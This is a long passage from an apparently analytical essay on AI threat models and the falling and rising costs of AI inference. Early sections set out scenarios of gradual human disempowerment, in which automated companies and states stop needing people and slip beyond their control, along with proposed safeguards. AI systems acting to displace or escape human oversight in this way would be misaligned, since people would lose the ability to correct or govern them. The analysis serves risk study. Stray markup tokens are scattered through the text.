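But it isn't obvious how much agreement is too much. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement of this depends on what a researcher thinks independent models would do, and on which models and questions the test includes. For example, if a question has one tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models might choose it. The evidence supports the claim that counting suppliers overstates variety, but it doesn't show how often a shared fault would cause a disaster.

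### Companies and states that no longer need people

A society could also lose control of AI without any sudden failure. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), an early version of this argument, tells several stories about a "production web". In the first, companies buy software that advises managers and then let it manage staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other, in industries from raw materials to construction, until they can operate without anyone outside the web. They replace their remaining workers with faster and cheaper software and robots, which is the step that depends on price.

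The companies sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Their software pursues production in ways that no longer match what people want. By the time people agree that this is dangerous, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The web of companies eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

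Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who leads. In the same way, competition would push companies towards automation whether managers or engineers lost their jobs first. Fixing or closing one company wouldn't stop the process, because rivals would take over its work.

One weakness of the story is that an automated company whose software did what shareholders wanted could trade just as fast and hand them the profits. Competition rewards efficiency, but Critch needs a further reason why the companies' goals would drift from their owners' goals.

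Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer such a reason. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's work, and that this would change in stages:

1. AI does most work for less than people charge, and a company can add another AI worker for the cost of the computing power.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, so wages shrink as a share of the economy. People have less to spend, and producers have less reason to make what they want.
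3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. They no longer need an educated, cooperative population to raise money, and AI can also replace many of the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.
4. Companies and governments use their growing power to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.
5. People can no longer influence these institutions enough to reverse the change, and may eventually struggle to obtain food and shelter.

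Price matters at the first stage because an employer has little reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. At Epoch AI's cost ratios of 1% to 20% for software tasks, someone who earns $50 an hour could ask for only 50 cents to $10. For now, people avoid this by doing the parts of a job that AI can't. Kulveit and colleagues include a model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything, so rising wages wouldn't prove that people were safe.

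The best evidence offered for the political stage comes from states that rely on oil revenue, which tax their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison is imperfect because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and police, but this difference suggests that a state funded and staffed by AI would depend even less on its citizens.

People who own shares in AI companies might keep their influence without working, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most of those aristocrats did not starve, so the example is closer to what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, than to a catastrophe in which people can't meet basic needs.

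### Whether people could keep control

Governments, courts and markets already manage millions of people and companies with conflicting aims. They might be able to manage AI systems too, especially since those systems would deal with each other through messages and payments that outsiders can record. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree. They think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can set rules for transactions without understanding what happens inside a model.

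Several of their proposals work by making interaction more expensive. They suggest a tiny tax on each exchange, because an agent that can act for almost nothing can flood others with offers or requests. A tax of a tenth of a cent would hardly change the price of an ordinary purchase, but a million speculative offers would cost $1,000. They also propose automatic halts when activity rises too quickly, like those on stock exchanges. Someone would have to impose these rules on everyone, because an agent that spends extra computation on safety checks costs more to run and could lose customers to one that doesn't.

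Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would restrain one another if all of them needed people less. An institution can influence the ones meant to restrain it, as the tobacco industry did when it used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Attempts to help people can also make them more dependent. If a government taxes AI companies to support citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens will need the government's support after it has stopped relying on them. This argument is more convincing about the later stages of the process than the early ones, when people would still have votes, savings and most of the jobs.

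People could also take decisions back from AI, but a task that a machine does for 1% to 20% of what a person charges would become 5 to 100 times as expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade rules that cost them so much, and countries with strict rules to fall behind those without. People might also have lost the skills, since few will spend years training for work they expect a machine to do. In one of Critch's stories, governments want to close the automated companies but would have to fight a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. International rules could reduce the pressure to compete, though Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence as mostly temporary.

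How much time people have depends on more than price. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think its effects on society will be limited by how fast people and organizations change, which will be slower. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The paper continues the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. If they are right, a tenfold fall in the price of tokens will bring much less than a tenfold rise in the work that companies hand over to AI.

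Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument applies over decades as well as years. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles, for example by making drug trials faster, so they don't treat delay as a protection in itself. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead questions the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. A society in serious trouble might stop building data centres long before AI could run everything.

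Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on aligning each model or keeping it out of the wrong hands. For a market full of similar agents, resilience could mean automatic halts, backup systems that use a different model, and staff who still know how to do the work. These measures cost money every day but help only in a crisis, so cheap inference makes them look wasteful to any company that compares a backup team's wages with its token bill.

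Resilience is less useful against gradual disempowerment, because nothing visibly breaks and people would first have to notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and recording the fraction of major decisions at large companies that AI systems make.

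## Is capable AI getting cheaper or dearer to run?

Each of the four views assumes a price for capable AI, but that price depends on how capable the system has to be. Matching last year's best model costs far less than it did a year ago, but getting the best available result often costs more than it did then. People can reach opposite conclusions about which dangers to expect, depending on which of these trends they focus on.

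### The price of a fixed level of ability

To measure how quickly AI gets cheaper, researchers choose a test score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI did this in 2025 with six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It took the scores of well-known models as milestones and fitted a trend to the prices of models that later matched them. The price per token of models that matched GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions (the GPQA Diamond test) fell 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

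In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of the science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The price of matching or beating GPT-4's score had fallen about 310-fold in 21 months, or 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 40-fold a year is higher because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

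The 900-fold rate comes from an even shorter record. Matching GPT-4o on the same questions cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and 12 cents in December, about a 60-fold fall in seven months. The annual rate assumes prices would have kept falling at that pace for another five months. At the slow end of the range, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a general-knowledge test fell from $2 to 7 cents in 19 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops had all come in the latest year and might not last.

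*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, prices a whole test instead of a token. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, which they took from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this relation:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient c shows how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model with a lower score and a higher price than an earlier one. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for the science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year for competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the estimate was 4.7 a year, but with only 13 price points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent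 with no fall.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) studies the list prices of AI models. GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, cost 10 cents in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year. Du sorts models by price into an economy tier (under $0.50 per million input tokens), a middle tier and a flagship tier (over $5), and fits an exponential decline to each. Prices took 1.10 years to halve in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the middle tier and 3.59 years in the flagship tier. The flagship trend explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices, so it is almost no help in predicting what the next top model will cost.

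| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on a test, priced per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Score on a test, priced per run of the test | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5-fold to 12-fold |
| Du | Price tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2-fold to 1.9-fold |

### Why the estimates differ so much

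Du's rates are low mainly because the tiers don't hold ability fixed. When a developer finds a way to sell flagship ability for $1, the new model goes into the middle tier, and the flagship average doesn't change. At the economy tier's rate, prices would have fallen only 19-fold between GPT-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so most of the 600-fold fall came from abilities moving from expensive tiers to cheap ones. Du's rates therefore describe what companies charge in each part of the market rather than how fast the price of a given ability falls.

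Epoch AI's estimates differ from those of Gundlach's group partly because of how they account for the number of tokens a model uses. Suppose a new model costs a fortieth as much per token as an old one but uses eight times as many tokens to reach the same score. A study of token prices would record a 40-fold fall, but the customer's bill would fall only fivefold. Reasoning models made this difference much larger. In a footnote to its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that this makes its earlier study less than ideal as evidence, and adds that training aimed at well-known tests probably exaggerated the trend.

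WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that few developers are likely to have trained for. Between 2023 and 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on it, counting every token the model used, halved about every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year. The cost of matching GPT-4's score fell from about 60 cents a task to about 0.14 cents.

How fast the price falls also depends on how new the ability is. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their scores on the science questions, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest only 1.7-fold. At first, only one or two suppliers offer a new level of ability, at a high price, but other developers soon match it with smaller models. Once several companies sell it for a few cents, the price has less room to fall. A study that tracks new levels for a few months will therefore find much faster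 price falls than one that tracks old levels for years.

A reasonable working estimate is that the price of using an AI ability that is new but no longer unique falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Costs may fall more slowly for anyone running their own model, because some of the price drop comes from sellers accepting lower profits. Open-weight models give a better idea of the underlying cost, since any company can serve them and competition keeps margins thin. Gundlach's group found that the cost of these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, so better models and software account for the remaining factor of a little over three.

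Du attributes even less to hardware, and thinks market power accounts for a large part of the price of reasoning. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Reasoning could therefore be sold for less than o1's price, but these prices don't show what o1 cost OpenAI to run.

### The price of the best performance

*The Price of Progress* also reports that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two findings are compatible because a small gain over the record can require much more computation. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, setting a record costs 10 times as much.

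Together, the two trends give a rough estimate of the premium for leading. If last year's record is now 5 to 10 times cheaper to match, and this year's costs 3 to 18 times what last year's did at the time, then setting the new record costs 15 to 180 times as much as matching the old one. A user who can wait a year therefore pays a small fraction of what a user who can't wait does.

Some apparent progress comes from this extra spending. Among models that offered the best value on the science questions, scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Cost mattered much less in mathematics and software. On the mathematics test, a 10-cent run matched the score that a $1 run had reached about three months earlier. These comparisons are correlations, and higher spending may partly be a proxy for other improvements in the newer models.

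The rising costs also started very low. Among models that had offered the best value at some point, the median cost of the whole science test was 8 cents. If that rose 100-fold, the test would cost $8, still much less than asking a scientist. Whether the trend makes AI uneconomic depends on how its cost compares with that of a person doing the same work.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

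METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, provides the data for that comparison. It gives agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks to find out how long each takes. It then fits a curve for each model, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses this figure as its example. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

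METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains several limits of its measurements. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are tidier than most jobs. The people who set the times were new to each project, and an employee who already knew the code would be faster. A 50% horizon doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

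Ord saw a larger gap in these results, which was that they left out the cost. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year but the cost of a task also triples, they stay exactly as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than that, the record horizons become like Formula 1 cars, impressive but impractical. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), therefore asks what an agent costs per hour:

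hourly cost = cost of a task at the horizon ÷ length of the horizon

METR's total spending couldn't answer this. Its testers want to know the best a model can do, so they often keep paying for computation long after the results have stopped improving. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5, which shows how each agent's horizon grows as the budget for each task rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. He found two points on each agent's curve:

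1. The sweet spot is where the cheapest such line just touches the curve. The agent's hourly cost is lowest there, and beyond it each further dollar adds less than the one before.
2. The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost $240 instead of about $10. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. That is $525 per task, compared with $180 for an engineer, and o3 would fail half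 the time.

Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, and infers that practical uses will fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. He also points out that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which was unusually expensive, so their real costs could be several times lower. If o3's real cost were a third of the estimate, it would be about $117 an hour, slightly less than the engineer's. Much of the upward trend depends on these OpenAI models.

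### Whether longer tasks explain the rising cost

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) argues that an agent's bill can rise because the agent is doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or because it is using more computation relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

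Greenblatt expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does, until the model nears its limit and extra spending achieves little. Better models reach that limit at longer tasks. He illustrates this with invented data and only suspects that it describes most progress in 2025. He thinks some achievements, such as AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on spending more relative to human cost.

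In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, Ord replied that the hourly cost could rise along with the total, and doubted that Greenblatt had yet found the right way to separate the two kinds of increase. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when a tester cuts an agent off early, not the best performance available at each price. An agent set up to work within a tight budget would probably do better.

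A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data included a fuller version of this check. Its author estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens and the model's prices, then divided it by the cost of having a person do the same task. The result is the cost ratio, which was 1% to 20% for software tasks in Epoch AI's earlier figures.

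The analysis covers each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of its 50% horizon. The median cost ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, and it hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If the engineer costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 an hour for the agent. Among successful runs, longer tasks didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones.

The reanalysis also asked how quickly horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a small share of the human cost. An affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half:

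chance of success × chance that a successful run stays within the cap

With no cap on cost, time horizons doubled about every three months after 2024. With cost capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human engineer's, they still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. The tightest cap allows $3.75 to replace an hour of the engineer's time. Some models couldn't meet it, but enough could that the trend barely changed.

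### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

Ord divides the budget for each task by the horizon it makes possible. The reanalysis argues that this mixes up tasks of different lengths. METR calculates a horizon from all of a model's successes and failures, so a success on an eight-hour task raises even a two-hour horizon. The budget must therefore cover those long tasks.

GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours, for example, had a median cost of $1.29. But by Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon comes from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours.

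Suppose a $10 budget is just enough for a four-hour task, or $2.50 per hour of human work, and gives the model a horizon of 1.6 hours. A typical 90-minute task costs $1.29, or 86 cents per hour. Ord's method divides $10 by 1.6 hours and gets $6.25, which is higher than the hourly cost of either task. Across the models in the reanalysis, its version of the method gave $5 to $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near the horizon. Because the errors vary so much between models, even the upward trend could come from the method.

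The reanalysis has weaknesses of its own, and its author, who had comments from Ord on a draft, lists most of them:

- Agents may succeed mainly on the cheapest tasks of each length, which would make the 3% figure too low for ordinary work. The same bias could explain why long tasks look as cheap as short ones.
- Failed runs also cost money. Including them raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, though not for most other models.
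- METR used different software to run different agents, so part of the difference in cost may come from that software.
- The data gave only a total number of tokens for each run, so the author assumed that half were input and half output. Agents usually read far more than they write, and input is cheaper, so this assumption could make agents look too expensive.

To reduce the first problem, the author also looked at each model's 80% horizon, where agents complete most tasks and so can't be succeeding only at the easy ones. The cost ratio there was still well below 1, and it didn't rise over time.

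The reanalysis is more convincing about the cost of work that agents can already do. Ord's budget shows how quickly returns diminish when someone pushes a model towards its limit, but it isn't the cost of any particular task. His evidence matters much more to a buyer who needs the hardest task a model can manage than to a company choosing which routine work to automate.

Even at a cost ratio of 3%, a company can save much less than 97% because some attempts fail and people may need to check the work. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, an hour's work takes two attempts on average, or $7.20. If an engineer who charges $120 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt, the checks add $24. The total is then about $31, or 26% of the engineer's hourly rate. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails.

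The evidence on horizons is also becoming less useful. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the results on 228 of METR's tasks and found that the time people need to complete a task is, overall, a good guide to its difficulty for AI, though the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Neither Ord's chart nor the reanalysis covers the strongest models of late 2026.

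### Comparing agents and researchers on the same budget

A pass or fail mark doesn't show how much a result improves with more spending. METR (2026) therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR attributes this to the limited kinds of improvement agents can find. Agents find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out, so running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

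METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to make the program 1% faster, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and ran six agents starting from the March 2026 record, when training took about 86 seconds.

After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated expenditure horizons of between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the programs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make the program faster. However, $3,000 of human work improves the program by only about 1.2%, so the agents were useful for small gains but couldn't replace the contributors. METR tested agents working alone, and people using agents might do better than either agents or people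 alone.

In most of the runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, partly because METR had given the agents constant access to expensive chips. Free tokens would have cut the cost of most runs by only 10% to 30%. The chips for experiments cost much more than the digital researchers using them, although accounts of AI rapidly improving itself often focus on how many such researchers a company can run.

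*TasteVal* (2026), published three months later, gives a different result. It compared models with human experts on machine-learning research problems, using a total cost that combined model usage, chips at $2.50 an hour and human labour at $119 an hour. On four tasks it charts individually, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently outperformed the experts at lower cost within the budgets tested. People never became better value on those tasks, so the model had no clear expenditure horizon.

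The difference may come from the tasks as well as the newer model. Many people had already spent more than a year speeding up NanoGPT, so few easy gains were left. *TasteVal*'s experts started on problems that had received less work, and their results varied widely. AI research at laboratories includes both kinds of work, and an agent that can explore a new problem cheaply may still be poor value for finding the last 1% of improvement on an old one.

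### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

By early 2026, prices for different models had diverged widely. Du found that the median price had fallen from about $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50. But while the cheapest models cost one cent, OpenAI's o1-pro still cost $150, more than twice what GPT-3 had cost in 2020.

A customer's bill depends on more than these prices:

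bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Ord estimates that over seven years, models came to have about 4,000 times as many parameters and to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Without efficiency gains, the computation per task would have grown about 400 million-fold. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Even if the price per token fell tenfold in the meantime, the agent's run would cost about 120 times as much as the chat.

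Longer tasks raise bills without making AI worse value. If the longest task an agent can usually attempt doubles in length every three months, it becomes 16 times as long in a year. If the agent still costs 3% of what an engineer charges, its bill for such a task would rise from $3.60 for one hour of human work to about $58 for 16 hours. The engineer would charge $120 for the shorter task and $1,920 for the longer one, so the customer would also save 16 times as much.

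Companies may also choose to spend more on AI relative to the human cost. The reanalysis treats this as a further source of progress, because a company that now pays 3% of the human cost could pay much more and still save money. Its spending could rise about 33-fold before it matched the human cost. If spending grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as the cost of record scores did, it would reach that point in about one to three years. After that, progress from higher spending would be worth paying for only where AI was faster or better than people.

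Score charts that leave out cost can't show whether a new model scores higher only because more was spent on running it. METR has proposed several ways to include cost, such as subtracting what a run cost from the value of its result. A model that gains two points by spending ten times as much would then get less credit than one that gains them at no extra cost.

### The price that matters to each threat model

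Whether a population of AI copies can pay for its own growth depends on how the full cost of a copy's work compares with what it earns. At a cost ratio of 3%, a copy paid at human rates could fund about 33 others. If its customers also paid for failed attempts and human checks, as in the example above, the total would come to 26% of the human cost, and the same pay would support fewer than four. Growth would still be possible, but it would depend heavily on whether customers trusted the work enough to stop checking it. For AI that improves itself, the cost of experiments may matter more than either ratio.

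The danger from expensive AI depends on the price of the best performance. Setting a new performance record has become more expensive, which supports Ord's concern about unequal access. But the same abilities then become cheaper so quickly that any one advantage probably lasts only a year or two. A government that could pay 100 times the usual price would stay ahead only if it kept paying that much for each new generation of models.

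Threat models that involve bounded services or many interacting systems require only modest AI capabilities, which are already extremely cheap. In late 2024, a model that was better than GPT-3.5 at general knowledge cost 7 cents per million tokens, so reading a 600-token page cost about four thousandths of a cent. The price of such basic capabilities is now falling slowly, but this hardly matters when running them costs less than integrating them into almost any product. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, requires AI to replace whole jobs. The cost of AI relative to human workers then matters more than the token price, and that cost has to include the people who still check the work.

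## Do low prices favour one general model or many specialised ones?

Krejsa and von Davier, among others, expect cheap inference to bring many specialised systems. But a company that can buy a good answer from a general model for a fraction of a cent has less reason to build its own system.

### When a specialised system pays for itself

Suppose a company has to sort its customers' emails. It can pay a general model for each email, or build a system that does nothing else. Let F be the fixed cost of building and testing the specialised system, n its running cost per task, and g the general model's price per task. Over M tasks, the general model costs g × M and the specialised system costs F + n × M, so building it pays when:

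M > F ÷ (g − n)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that F is $50,000, g is 2 cents and n is 0.2 cents. Each task then saves 1.8 cents, and the company breaks even after about 2.8 million tasks. If g and n both fall tenfold, each task saves only 0.18 cents, and breaking even takes about 28 million tasks. At 10,000 emails a day, that would take more than seven years, compared with nine months at the old prices. For a fixed amount of work, cheaper inference therefore weakens the cost case for specialising.

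The specialised system also has to compete with next year's general models. If g fell steadily by a factor of ten over the first year while n stayed the same, the company would recover only about $21,000 of its $50,000. By the end of the year the two systems would cost the same to run, so the savings would stop.

Mistakes can matter more than either price. If the specialised system makes one extra error per thousand tasks, and each error costs $18 to fix, the errors cancel the saving of 1.8 cents per task. If prices fall tenfold, the saving shrinks to 0.18 cents, and errors costing $1.80 each are enough to cancel it. A specialised system that makes fewer errors saves money on corrections as well. Accuracy therefore matters more to the choice as tokens get cheaper.

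Customers can also lower g without building anything. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), putting 20 items into each prompt cost $4.80, compared with $16 for a plain GPT-3.5 baseline. With 50 items per prompt, the cost fell to $3.40, but the model returned no prediction for 41.5% of the items.

### Cheaper building and growing volumes

So far we have treated F and M as fixed, but AI is changing both. The computation to train a small model is already a tiny part of F. *MELABenchv1* (2025), which compares small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones on Maltese text, reports that fine-tuning one small model took about 7 × 10^15 FLOP per task on average. An H100 running at 30% of its peak would do this in 24 seconds, for about a cent. Most of F therefore goes to collecting examples and paying the people who build and test the system.

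General models can now do some of the work of building specialised ones. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), AI agents designed small models for monitoring the condition of machinery. Only 6 of the 58 designs by OpenAI's Astra used a neural network. The researchers then had Astra simplify its plans so that each training run took less than ten minutes on four ordinary processors. It scored 42.6 with the simplified plans, compared with 44.2 when it worked without a plan. Building a good specialised model at low cost still took a strong general model. Open-weight agents running locally scored 18 points below the weakest of the leading agents, and nothing the researchers tried closed the gap.

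*Weight Coding* (2026) describes agents that maintain a narrow system by directly editing the weights of a large recommendation model. In one test, the agents made part of the system 65% smaller without hurting its offline performance. The developers don't yet know whether such edits will keep working after the model is updated or its users' behaviour changes.

Volumes can also grow enough to offset lower prices. Since g × M is what a company would spend on the general model, the break-even rule can take another form:

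spending on the task × (1 − n ÷ g) > F

If g and n fall by the same factor, n ÷ g stays the same, and the decision depends only on total spending. Cheaper inference therefore strengthens the case for specialising if customers respond by spending more in total, and weakens it if they spend less.

On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November, while paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). Part of the fall in price came from agents, which mostly reread text that providers charge much less to process. The growth also includes new customers and new uses, whereas a specialised system needs one customer, or several with the same needs, to repeat one task millions of times.

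Spending had almost stopped growing by the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison while spending barely changed. A measure of price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of about 1, spending stays level and further price cuts don't encourage specialisation.

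### The case for small models

Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most agents use much larger models than they need. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Developers typically write long instructions that confine a general model to a few operations, such as producing a command in a format another program can read. Belcak and colleagues think a small model trained for those operations would do as well and make fewer formatting mistakes.

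Some small models already match much larger ones on some tasks. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times as fast. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

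They also outline how a company could convert an existing agent:

1. Record every call the agent makes to its model, apart from conversations with users.
2. Remove private information and collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Group similar calls to find tasks that keep recurring.
4. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the examples, sometimes by distilling the large model's answers.
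5. Retrain as the agent's work changes.

The agent's normal work supplies the training data, which makes F even smaller. Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over about 40% of the calls in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These are judgements about how each agent works, since nobody ran the converted versions. If the original calls all cost the same, replacing that many would save 36% to 68% of the bill. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the calls that still need a large model tend to be longer.

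### How general models absorb narrow work

Belcak and colleagues concede that large models might stay cheaper because of economies of scale, and say "the jury is still out". A provider can fill a general model's batches with requests from thousands of customers, whereas a specialised model may sit idle between tasks.

Erdil's formulas for serving costs show how large this effect can be. An H100 takes about 4 milliseconds to read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, so if it handles one request at a time, a million tokens cost about $2.40. Llama 3 70B is ten times as large, but Erdil estimated it costs $0.70 per million tokens in normal commercial use. A company that rents an H100 for $48 a day would have to generate more than about 69 million tokens a day for its small model to be cheaper. Belcak and colleagues reply that newer software lets operators share chips among models more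 flexibly, which would reduce the problem.

Larger models also still store more knowledge. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same companies on medical questions. The larger ones scored an average of 8.7 points higher on multiple-choice questions and 13.4 points higher when the models had to answer without seeing the choices. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the gap between small and large models in practice. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a company could close by training a small model for one medical task.

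Narrow data is sometimes not enough to train a narrow system. In experiments on an artificial task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn one narrow skill, because that skill depended on simpler ones that the broader data taught first. It also found that a model's skills are often spread across its parts, so an engineer can't simply extract one skill and discard the rest. Developers who want a specialist therefore have good reason to start with a general model, and some of its other abilities are likely to remain after they specialise it.

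### Phones, cars and private data

A device may need its own model even when a cloud model is cheaper. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves almost 3 metres during a 0.1-second exchange with a data centre, and some roads have no connection. A hospital may not want patients' records to leave the building.

These devices can't run the best general models. At 4 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in a recent phone's memory, while a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes. Even the small model would be fairly slow. A phone that reads 60 gigabytes per second from memory could generate at most 17 tokens per second, and running the model would drain its battery faster. Krejsa and von Davier warn that running AI on hundreds of millions of phones could use more electricity than doing the same work in data centres, because phones are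 less efficient.

Saving money is a weaker reason to run a model locally. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates that a $2,000 graphics card running Mistral's open-weight model Magistral Small pays for itself in 0.4 to 3 months, depending on which of five leading commercial models it replaces. But that assumes the owner needs up to 95 million tokens a month, and Magistral scored 12% to 16% lower than three of the five.

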